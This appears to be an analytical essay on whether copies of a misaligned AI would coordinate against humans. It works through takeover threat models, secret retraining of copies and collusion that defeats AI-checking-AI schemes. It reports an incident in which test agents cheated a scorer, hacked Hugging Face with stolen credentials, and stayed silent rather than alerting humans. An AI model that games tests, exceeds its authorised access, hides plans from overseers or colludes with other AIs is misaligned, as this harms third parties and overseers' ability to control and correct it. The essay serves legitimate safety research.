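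He thought superorganisms would have an edge in war too. Suppose a country could destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the country's inhabitants. People who value their own lives would see that as a catastrophe. The members of a superorganism would see it as no worse than everyday deletion, as long as the group could build new hardware and replace its losses.

Shulman also explained how selfishness could disappear from one generation of copies to the next. Suppose A cares only about its own future copies, makes B and C, and cares about both equally. A will get more of what it wants if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves, so it has reason to make them that way. A misaligned AI that could edit its own copies would have the same incentive to train them out of self-referring goals. But in the example of the thousand copies, the company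 controls training and decides which copies run, so the AI would have to do this in secret.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, doubted this in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that evolution and human organisations have produced much stronger loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a species do, and teams are more loyal than nations. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. If different parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of resources.

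Hanson objected that short-lived copies lose what they learn. If a thousand copies adapt to a thousand tasks, there may be no way to merge their skills into one mind, and a single version that is good on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Most of the gains Shulman described could also come from property rights, contracts and trade, so copies would not need to share all their values. Hanson wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". But he accepted that many workers would be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to work together.

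His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of this kind, in which all the copies of one person form a clan. Clan members trust each other more than they trust outsiders, but they work in teams with members of other clans. Many clans exist side by side, so loyalty among copies does not by itself produce a singleton.

Resetting language models to a saved state would be a strong remedy for differences that come from memories, and it already happens whenever a copy starts with an empty context. But it would not change goals that are present in the saved state. If each copy wants its own run to continue, each will object to being reset. Hao and Ho's models rarely accepted replacement by an identical copy once they had learned to identify with the running process. A successor starts from a different saved state, so resetting would not make it match its predecessor.

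### The cost of conflicting interests

Companies stop growing partly because people in a large organisation want different things. Managers have to monitor staff, staff hide information that would hurt them, and departments compete for budgets. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove nearly all of the resulting costs. If every worker were a copy that served the same person or held the same values, the copies could ask each other for information and expect honest answers. Such a company could grow far larger than any today, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

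Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion that other obstacles to coordination would remain. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he disagreed with its aims. Copies would also have to send each other information, and some would be better at certain jobs than others. Dai suggested separate divisions that mostly run themselves, with a central office looking for occasional chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were probably a bigger problem than the ones he had raised. Dai remained somewhat unsure because of Hanson's remark about matching values. He had asked Hanson what else gets in the way of coordination and had not received an answer.

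Another reader in that discussion quoted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that is relevant to whether humans could find an ally inside the AI. Bostrom suggested that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or turn into informants. This would also make it easier for the AI to keep a secret for a long time.

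Both arguments depend on the copies having the same values, so they don't show that copies with different values would stay together. Dai thought that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably still keep their values in line with the whole, whereas specialised emulations would drift apart. But developers often specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which can have unintended effects on the rest of its behaviour. These effects might not make the copies' long-term aims diverge, but they make Dai's assumption less reliable. Copies that specialise only through their prompts would avoid this problem but would be less specialised.

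### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes assumes that the copies are united. He used Ajeya Cotra's figures to estimate that a company that built the first AI of roughly human ability could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each on the computers that had trained it. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers would grow.

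The copies would need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky imagines them persuading or paying people to rent property and servers, or making a company's systems appear to be hard at work while using them for something else. In the meantime most copies would behave well, much as people who want to overthrow their government avoid hopeless attacks until they have a real chance.

He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate against humanity, and he leaves the reasons for later essays. His reply to the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs depends on the same assumption, because having more owners makes no difference if all the AIs are willing to work together.

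Critics have objected that this premise assumes the copies want to coordinate, are willing to and are able to. Retraining and successors threaten the desire to coordinate, since some copies may end up not wanting a takeover at all. Self-referring goals threaten the willingness, since a copy that would gain from a successful takeover might still report the plan if it feared that another copy would report first.

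Each copy's willingness to report the plan matters more when there are many copies. Suppose each of a thousand copies independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 200,000 copies it would be nearly certain. If the copies' choices were perfectly linked, the chance would stay at 0.1% however many there were. The correlation that helps two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore also help a large conspiracy stay secret. Real copies would fall somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation.

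Copies that agree on a plan may still be unable to coordinate. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply to Karnofsky, observes that bribing people, using military robots and protecting servers all seem to require a central body that keeps an accurate picture of the world and uses it to make joint plans. Sharing weights does not provide such a body. A copy with a narrow task and its own memory might agree with the plan but not know what to do next, or might never hear of it.

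Copies inside a company would also be making their plans on the company's computers. If they write to each other by email, an employee can pretend to be a copy and ask about the plan, and a tool that lets copies verify each other's intentions may let the company check them too. This gives people an advantage while they control the servers, but it would shrink as the copies became better at hiding their plans than people were at finding them.

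## What groups of AI copies have done so far

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to each other, and about 700 of them then attacked another company. An agent here is a copy of a language model that runs commands on a computer to complete a task. Nearly all of these agents ran the same weights. They were trying to pass a test, not take over the world. But nobody had told them to work together, and a few objected to what the others were doing, so the incident is evidence about how united copies of one model are likely to be.

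Most of the public evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day as theirs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

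### An unauthorised message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the flaw does not give an attacker enough access. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7, each in its own closed computing environment. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

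The agents could download software from a shared store. One agent concluded that its exercise was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same store and realised they could see the names of any folders it created there. On the evening of July 8, it asked for help by creating a folder with its message as the name. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Newcomers were often delighted. One wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

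Agents built message boards like this repeatedly. They had used the same store to leave each other messages in June, and OpenAI wiped it on July 6 after a security investigation. On July 8, new agents started two more boards about five hours apart, and PHASEONE10841, which started the second, did not know about the first. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to build such boards since at least May. Wiping a shared memory can remove a value that copies picked up from each other's notes, but here the habit returned with the next batch of agents, as expected if it came from training.

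The agents also arrived at the same ideas separately. When the list of messages grew too long to read comfortably, one agent created a personal mailbox folder, which nobody used. About five hours later a different agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, had the same idea, and this time other agents adopted it. Agents also often understood messages too terse for an outsider to make much sense of. The investigators suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar exercises.

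Within an hour of the first message, an agent worked out how the test generated its flags, so any agent could compute the correct flag without solving the task. Another agent soon confirmed the method. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to get past this check. OpenAI had not included it in its version of the test, so the cheat would have worked.

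The agents organised this work themselves. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget of computing time. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

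### How 700 agents joined an attack

Some agents thought that records of earlier tests stored on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them, known as 38148c, found valid credentials for the site exposed online and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning it found that uploading a malicious dataset would make a Hugging Face server hand over unrelated files. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work. By late afternoon another agent could run its own code on the company's machines, and by the next morning the agents had obtained private database records and code.

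Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something external ended these runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

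Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said at Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, that his security team first saw a great many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and realised from their number and strangeness that this was not an ordinary human attack. He also said that the agents had stolen no critical information, according to ETN's Finnish news article *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

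An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
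| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they hoped to gain something for their own exercise, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Their hopes were often vague. For example, the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines had reasoned only that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left.

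The scoring gave agents with impossible exercises little reason not to join the others in cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent that could not solve its exercise received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, reports that Knox thought this was probably one cause of the behaviour.

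### The agents that objected

Many agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe no other complete refusal, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds, so they could easily have missed others.

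Other agents limited what they would do. One held a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. Another agent found somebody's email login on a computer the group had broken into and considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would amount to manipulating a real researcher, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan, even though it had found the stolen credentials and devised the malicious dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

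So individual copies differed in what they were willing to do, but those that objected rarely opposed the others. An agent that stops at a certain point and lets the others carry on has not formed a faction, because it isn't working against them. Even the agent that refused seems only to have kept away. Another agent's reasoning shows how the group's behaviour could weaken an objection. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

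None of the agents told a human. The investigators had a classifier search all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting people, and found three to six real examples. In each, the agent briefly considered the idea and dropped it. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to report because there was no user to talk to, and they did not look for another way. Some reported a problem on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One asked the board for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

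The silence of all 1,200 agents doesn't show that copies never inform on each other. If each agent had independently had a 0.1% chance of telling a human, there would still have been about a 30% chance (0.999¹²⁰⁰) that none did. The silence does make a rate much above 0.25% unlikely, because at that rate the chance that all 1,200 kept quiet would be only about 5%. But even a 0.1% rate would produce about 200 informers among the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027*. If the copies' choices were closely linked, the 1,200 silent agents would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 1,200.

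The agents also had no contact to report to and had been offered nothing for reporting, so telling a human would have taken initiative. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what a copy would do if it had a working channel to a person and was promised something in return.

### Holds, vetoes and a forged identity

The agents needed rules because they shared things, such as a hacked computer that gave them better access to the internet. They developed signals for this, using "hold" to tell others to wait, "go" to tell them to proceed, and "veto" to block a plan. Particular agents owned particular resources. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra said that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes.

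Sometimes the rules worked well. One team had placed a modified program in shared storage, where only its owner, agent B, was allowed to write. The program disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated over whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the program missing. After recalling how another agent had handled a similar emergency, D announced a countdown to allow time for a veto. None came, so D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing and monitor the target.

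In other cases the rules were close to useless. One agent proposed a risky action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Another agent, waiting for permission, noticed that many others were ignoring the hold and that the queue was probably overwhelmed, but kept waiting. A third had issued a hold to protect code it had prepared, then found that somebody had changed the code. It wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and decided to change the code back immediately and post a veto.

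These incidents are the closest things to a fight in the record, but the agents involved still wanted the same result. They got in each other's way because hundreds of them were working quickly through a list of folder names. As Hanson said of emulations, agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. A person who offered to help the agent whose code had been changed would have found it annoyed with the attackers but still working with them, and fixing the code would probably have ended the quarrel.

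The rules also had an unwelcome effect on how agents thought about permission. One agent gained access to credentials for a cloud computing service. It noted that no hold applied and that the board had not forbidden using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It considered what the other agents allowed, without considering the real owners.

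On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unintended action. Another worried that someone might be impersonating agents on purpose, because anyone could post under any name. In response, an agent introduced cryptographic signatures. It published a public key and signed its messages with the matching private key, so that others could check that a message came from the holder of that key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages.

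A signature of this kind shows that two messages came from the same sender, but not who the sender is or what it wants. An OpenAI employee who joined the board with a new key would have looked the same as an agent that arrived late. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, the agents set up a usable system within hours of noticing the problem, though they had never been asked to secure their communications. People who planned to confuse a group of copies with forged messages would have less time than they might expect.

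### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. To learn how the scorer worked, for instance, an agent could set a trip-wire, a small program that would send information to the board when the scorer read the agent's answer. The agent's run ended once it submitted that answer, so only the others could learn anything. A mistake could also make the scoring fail. In another kind of experiment, an agent had to crash the program it was supposed to hack, in the hope that an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent had almost certainly failed its exercise.

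The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. The summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) calls these recruits "sacrificial" agents. Some went willingly, others needed persuading. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to crash its program, then asked for two more hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness told it to go ahead, and it decided to honour the promise.

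Another agent, 49903, had invented the trip-wire and inspired others to try it, but it deleted its own minutes before submitting. It estimated that there was a more than 10% risk of spoiling its submission, and that the group would learn little from the experiment. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had "chickened out". Its reasoning looks sensible for an agent that cared mostly about its own result. The contrast with KAM1196A suggests that two agents from the same test could weigh their own runs against the group quite differently.

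Most of the agents that took the risk had less to lose than it seems. Agents that had already seen the computed flag believed the scorer would fail them for it, and called themselves "poisoned". As an invented example, suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. By going ahead, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 2 in total. An agent that cares only about itself would still refuse, but one that values another agent's pass at just over 1% of its own would accept, so an agent could sacrifice itself without being very devoted to its peers.

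The sacrifices do show that many agents cared at least somewhat about others, which matters for the argument about selfish copies. OpenAI scored each agent separately, so purely selfish copies would have had little reason to help each other. Yet agents freely posted their discoveries, and some used their last minutes to pass on notes. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding, where an agent works on its own exercise and leaves the general research to others. Agents did prefer work that would also help themselves, and a small fraction stuck to their own exercise, but the investigators saw no agent trying to exploit the rest. Agents rarely made explicit bargains, offering help only in exchange for the same help.

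Training may explain some of this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, so these agents may have treated a request on the board as an instruction. If so, training copies less for teamwork might make them cooperate less in a conspiracy, but it would also make them worse at legitimate teamwork.

The agents showed much less interest in keeping each other running. One agent took a risky test at another's urging and fell silent, and within about ten minutes the others had declared it permanently gone and warned everyone not to repeat the test. They were protecting agents from a pointless loss, but they argued for losses that served the group, in one message asking a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Shulman's superorganisms would treat their members in much the same way. Nobody was threatening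 to shut the agents down, though, so this doesn't show how they would have responded to such a threat.

### Loyalty to copies, or a common problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought of themselves as one. They called each other "peers" and spoke of "the collective". Some formed what they called exact task teams, made up of agents with the same exercise, and PHASEONE10841 handed its research to an agent it described as an "exact duplicate". But the duplicate chose a new name to distinguish itself from its predecessor, and agents wrote about passing their own exercises as something separate from the group's success. In their reasoning, agents also used "we" to mean their own run, as when one wrote that "we" had a large budget left, so the pronoun is weak evidence of what they took themselves to be.

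A team of strangers with the same exercise might have done all of this too. Every agent with an impossible exercise needed a general way to cheat, and one agent's pass did not reduce another's chance. Teams with the same exercise also had a practical reason to share notes. GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked on the same board as a much larger number of agents running the internal model, and Wijk and colleagues describe no dispute between the two groups. That is mild evidence that sharing a problem mattered more than sharing weights. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to run the same test with agents that knew they were dealing with copies and agents that knew they were not, preferably with something to compete for.

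The incident did not test what happens when copies compete and their goals about themselves conflict. If OpenAI had announced that only the best hundred agents would keep running, sharing a cheat would have helped a rival, and almost every agent would have thought the trip-wire experiments were not worthwhile. In the actual incident, the agents' self-interest mostly matched the interests of the group.

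The agents did not divide into rival blocs either. They had leaders, teams and "lanes" of work, and when a better opportunity appeared, hundreds of them moved to it. Because they moved so freely, agents had little reason to defend one team against another, which makes a lasting split less likely. But the board was only five days old, and most runs ended before a team could have developed interests to protect.

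### What the transcripts leave out

The 1,200 agents were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The investigators got transcripts mainly by searching for the location of the message board, so they saw the agents that had come across it. Most of the others probably never found it. Some may have had a chance to cheat or contact other agents and not taken it, and they would not be counted as dissenters. The figure of over 90% is therefore the share of agents already cooperating on a cheat that then joined a larger crime, so a high figure is to be expected. It doesn't estimate the chance that a random copy of the model would join a conspiracy.

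People also did not read most of what the agents wrote. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These assistants made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which Wijk and colleagues worry made the agents' motives look kinder and their coordination more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of it.

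OpenAI could also remove non-public details from the report before publication, and the investigators said it limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning they could quote. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they explicitly said so. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. Another asked for the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it.

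How the agents would have responded to an offer matters most for human leverage. OpenAI could have posted to the board that the scorer did not check how agents got the flag, or that any agent that reported the attack would pass. The agent that refused, the one that worried about deleting servers and perhaps the three to six that thought of telling a human seem the most likely to have accepted, but there is no record of anyone asking them. The experiment would be hard to run now. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and closed it to its own researchers.

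### Agents that found the board later

After Hugging Face locked the agents out, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages, in larger numbers than before. OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems between July 13 and July 19. These events fell outside the period that METR and Redwood examined, so the evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI.

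One plan was to replace the programs that agents had to hack with easier versions. The first agents built the easier versions and put them in the shared store, but failed to get them loaded. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the old messages on July 19, built on that work and succeeded.

This might reassure a misaligned AI that worries about its successors, since its notes could be enough to get a different model to finish what it started, without shaping that model's training. But the later agents could use the notes without adopting anyone's aims, because they wanted the same easier programs for their own exercises. A successor that wanted something else might learn only what its predecessor had been planning.

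## Whether rival factions would fight or settle between themselves

Unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, where one agent's pass took nothing from another, rival factions would compete for the same things. If 600 of the thousand copies wanted one future and 400 wanted a different one, both groups would need the same computers, and later the same world. Fighting would harm both groups, and if they saw this, they would have a reason to divide the computers and the world instead. People who hope to gain from a split tend to picture a fight, but a settlement could leave people worse off than the rivalry did, because the factions might also divide up what people own.

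### A prize worth 100

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the same problem for states. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome the war would produce. Fearon, a political scientist, asked what stops rational states from doing this.

Suppose factions A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fighting costs each side 10. On average, they can expect:

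- A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A should accept any share above 50 and B any share above 30, so every division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. If the prize is 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

Whether the factions settle depends largely on how much they would lose in a war relative to the prize. If the prize is the whole future, even ruinous losses may look small to an AI. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose only 0.1 by fighting. Then A wants at least 59.9 and B at least 39.9, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. A tiny misjudgement could then leave no deal that both would accept.

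Aversion to risk makes a deal easier. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that the first 25 units are worth as much to it as the other 75. A's 60% chance of winning all 100 units is then worth 0.6 × √100 = 6, the same as a certain 36 units, and B's 40% chance is worth 4, the same as a certain 16. Both sides would prefer any division that gives A between 36 and 84 units to a fight, even if fighting destroyed or used up nothing. Nobody knows which attitude to risk a misaligned AI would have. One that wanted as many solar panels as possible might value the last panel as much as the first and be willing to gamble, while a copy that only wanted its own run to continue would need very little and should be content with a small, safe share.

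### Hidden strength

The factions may be unable to settle if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A still gives itself a 60% chance, but B thinks its own chance is 70%. A wants at least 50 and B now wants at least 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Milder overconfidence would still allow a settlement. If B put its chance at 50%, it would want at least 40, leaving 10 to spare.

Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should make the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't. Telling each other may not resolve it, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria largely because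 it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders could not correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

Copies of one model would know far more about each other than Russia knew about Japan before their 1904 war. They would have the same skills, and they might be able to compare memories. But a fight between them would probably depend on what each had acquired separately, such as stolen passwords, control of particular servers and the trust of particular employees. If one faction has found a flaw in the other's servers, it can't prove this without showing the other what to repair. AIs would very likely judge each other's abilities better than states do, but they may be no better at judging hidden weapons.

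Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that ignorance explains long wars badly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. AIs that think quickly would presumably learn about each other quickly, so a fight that began in ignorance might soon end in a deal. Fearon notes that a state may also fight one opponent to impress others, which is how some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam. Similarly, a faction with five rivals might refuse a good offer from the weakest to avoid looking weak to the other four.

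### Promises that nobody enforces

Factions that agree about the odds may still be unable to trust each other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

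Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and only 45% of the time if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 65, which is 75 minus the 10 it would lose by fighting. B, which wins 55% of the time when it strikes first, needs at least 45. Together they need 110, so no division of 100 would keep both from attacking, although a 60–40 split would be better for both than a war. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had ever been large enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914. Between AI factions it might be larger, since one could delete the other's files or lock it out of its servers within seconds. But a faction with hidden backups would survive that, and a rival that knew about the backups would have less reason to strike.

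A rival that is growing stronger causes similar trouble. Suppose the prize yields 100 a month for ten months, and the winner of a war gets whatever remains. Faction A has a 60% chance of winning a war this month and a 90% chance from next month onwards.

- If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390.
- If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 for this month. After that, B's threat to fight is worth only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80, and A has no reason to pay it more. B gets 180.

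So B attacks, although both would prefer an agreement that gave B 400 over the ten months. B fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later attack by A. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes, including the one about striking first.

AI factions seem less able than states to reach a lasting settlement, because the balance of power between them can shift faster. A country's army rarely doubles in strength in a month, but an AI company can release a stronger model, move computers from one project to another, or retrain several hundred copies over a weekend. A faction that expects to lose half its members has a strong reason to act before that happens. Factions may also be unreliable partners because they can split again. An agreement with 600 copies is worth less if nobody knows which of them will be in charge when it has to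 be kept. Powell describes conflicts between states that happen only because one state contains groups that cannot commit to sharing the spoils.

Computers add a further difficulty because the factions would use them to compete for more of them. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. A faction that gave up servers in return for peace would likewise be less able to resist the next demand.

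Fearon points out that a growing power can make itself less threatening by giving away part of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let others have compensating territory. Similarly, A could give B half of the new computers. AIs might also have remedies that states lack. If the factions could inspect each other's code, they would have some evidence of each other's intentions. They could even build a joint successor that gives 60% weight to A's aims and 40% to B's, and hand everything over to it. McCluskey (2022), in *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, doubts that this would go smoothly. An AI's values may not take the form of a formula that can easily be combined with another, and each AI might suspect that the other had shown it false code. A misaligned AI already has reason to worry about whether a successor will share its aims, and it would be harder to build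 one that satisfies two parties who distrust each other.

### Stakes that won't divide

Some things, such as a throne or the last free place on a server, are hard to divide. If only two outcomes are possible, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because the parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. He mentions Mafia families that avoided wars by drawing lots for building contracts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies his account to states competing over AI, also finds indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations for war.

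Powell goes further and treats the problem as another case of promises that nobody can enforce. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war, A and B could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize. But the loser would then prefer to fight. Two copies that both want to keep running could toss a coin for the last place on the server, provided that the loser would accept the result. This would be easier for copies with an aim beyond themselves, since the bargain might still benefit the loser's aim.

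Factions with perfectly opposed aims would find it harder to settle. If A wants as much of something as possible and B wants as little as possible, whatever one gains the other loses, and there may be no bargain that pleases both. But such opposition would be a strange coincidence. Two AIs that want different things, such as solar panels and prime numbers, can both get much of what they want if the prize is large enough.

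### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs would solve all of these problems and that people would be left out of the solution. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists dozens of reasons to expect a catastrophe, and numbers 34 and 35 concern rivalry between AIs. Number 34 imagines twenty superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, which have different goals and share the world with humanity. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

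1. The twenty would all do better by cooperating than by working against each other.
2. They could make their agreements reliable by reasoning about each other's code.
3. People cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they cannot take part in these agreements.
4. The natural outcome is therefore that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

Fearon's account supports step 1 whenever fighting is costly. Step 2 assumes the AIs can confirm that the code they see is the code that runs, and McCluskey's doubts apply here. Step 3 is plausible, though people often make deals with others whose minds they cannot read, relying on courts, deposits or the threat of retaliation. Step 4 also requires that people have nothing the AIs want but cannot take, which the list does not state. If people could still switch off the computers, twenty AIs that left people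 out of the agreement would be taking a risk. So the claim is strongest once the AIs no longer depend on human labour, and much weaker for copies inside a company.

In number 35 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky says that schemes to play different AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can reason about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, while a second AI checks the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky also gives a version without any unusual decision theory, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside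 the design. A superhuman checker, unlike a person, can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

The checker doesn't need much confidence in the plan to stay quiet. Suppose its human employers would give it something worth 1 for reporting the design, and half the universe is worth 50 to it. It does better by staying quiet if it thinks the plan has more than a 2% chance of getting it that half. A better reward for reporting would raise that threshold, and so would any risk that staying quiet loses the checker what it already has.

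Yudkowsky limits the claim to AIs advanced enough to coordinate like this, and he says a human-level intelligence could not make the commitment in his example. So the argument does not rule out playing weaker AIs against each other, but it implies that this would stop working at some point, probably without any warning people could see.

### Rivals who talk mostly to each other

Others have argued that misaligned AIs would ally against people even if they couldn't read each other's code and didn't make decisions in the same way. Rival colonial powers hated each other and still cooperated to exploit the people whose land they took. In many countries, oligarchs who fear one another control the same government. On this account, the powerful parties reach agreements because they talk to each other far more often than to anyone else.

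Suppose two colonial powers both want a small community's land. One of the community's leaders offers to guide one power's soldiers and lead the other's into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the power considers it. But before its next meeting with the leader, its diplomats meet the other power a dozen times, and they hint at the offer to win a concession on an unrelated matter. The other power becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and then proposes a division of the land that is better than anything the leader could offer. Neither power dislikes the community in particular, but the community had no part in their talks.

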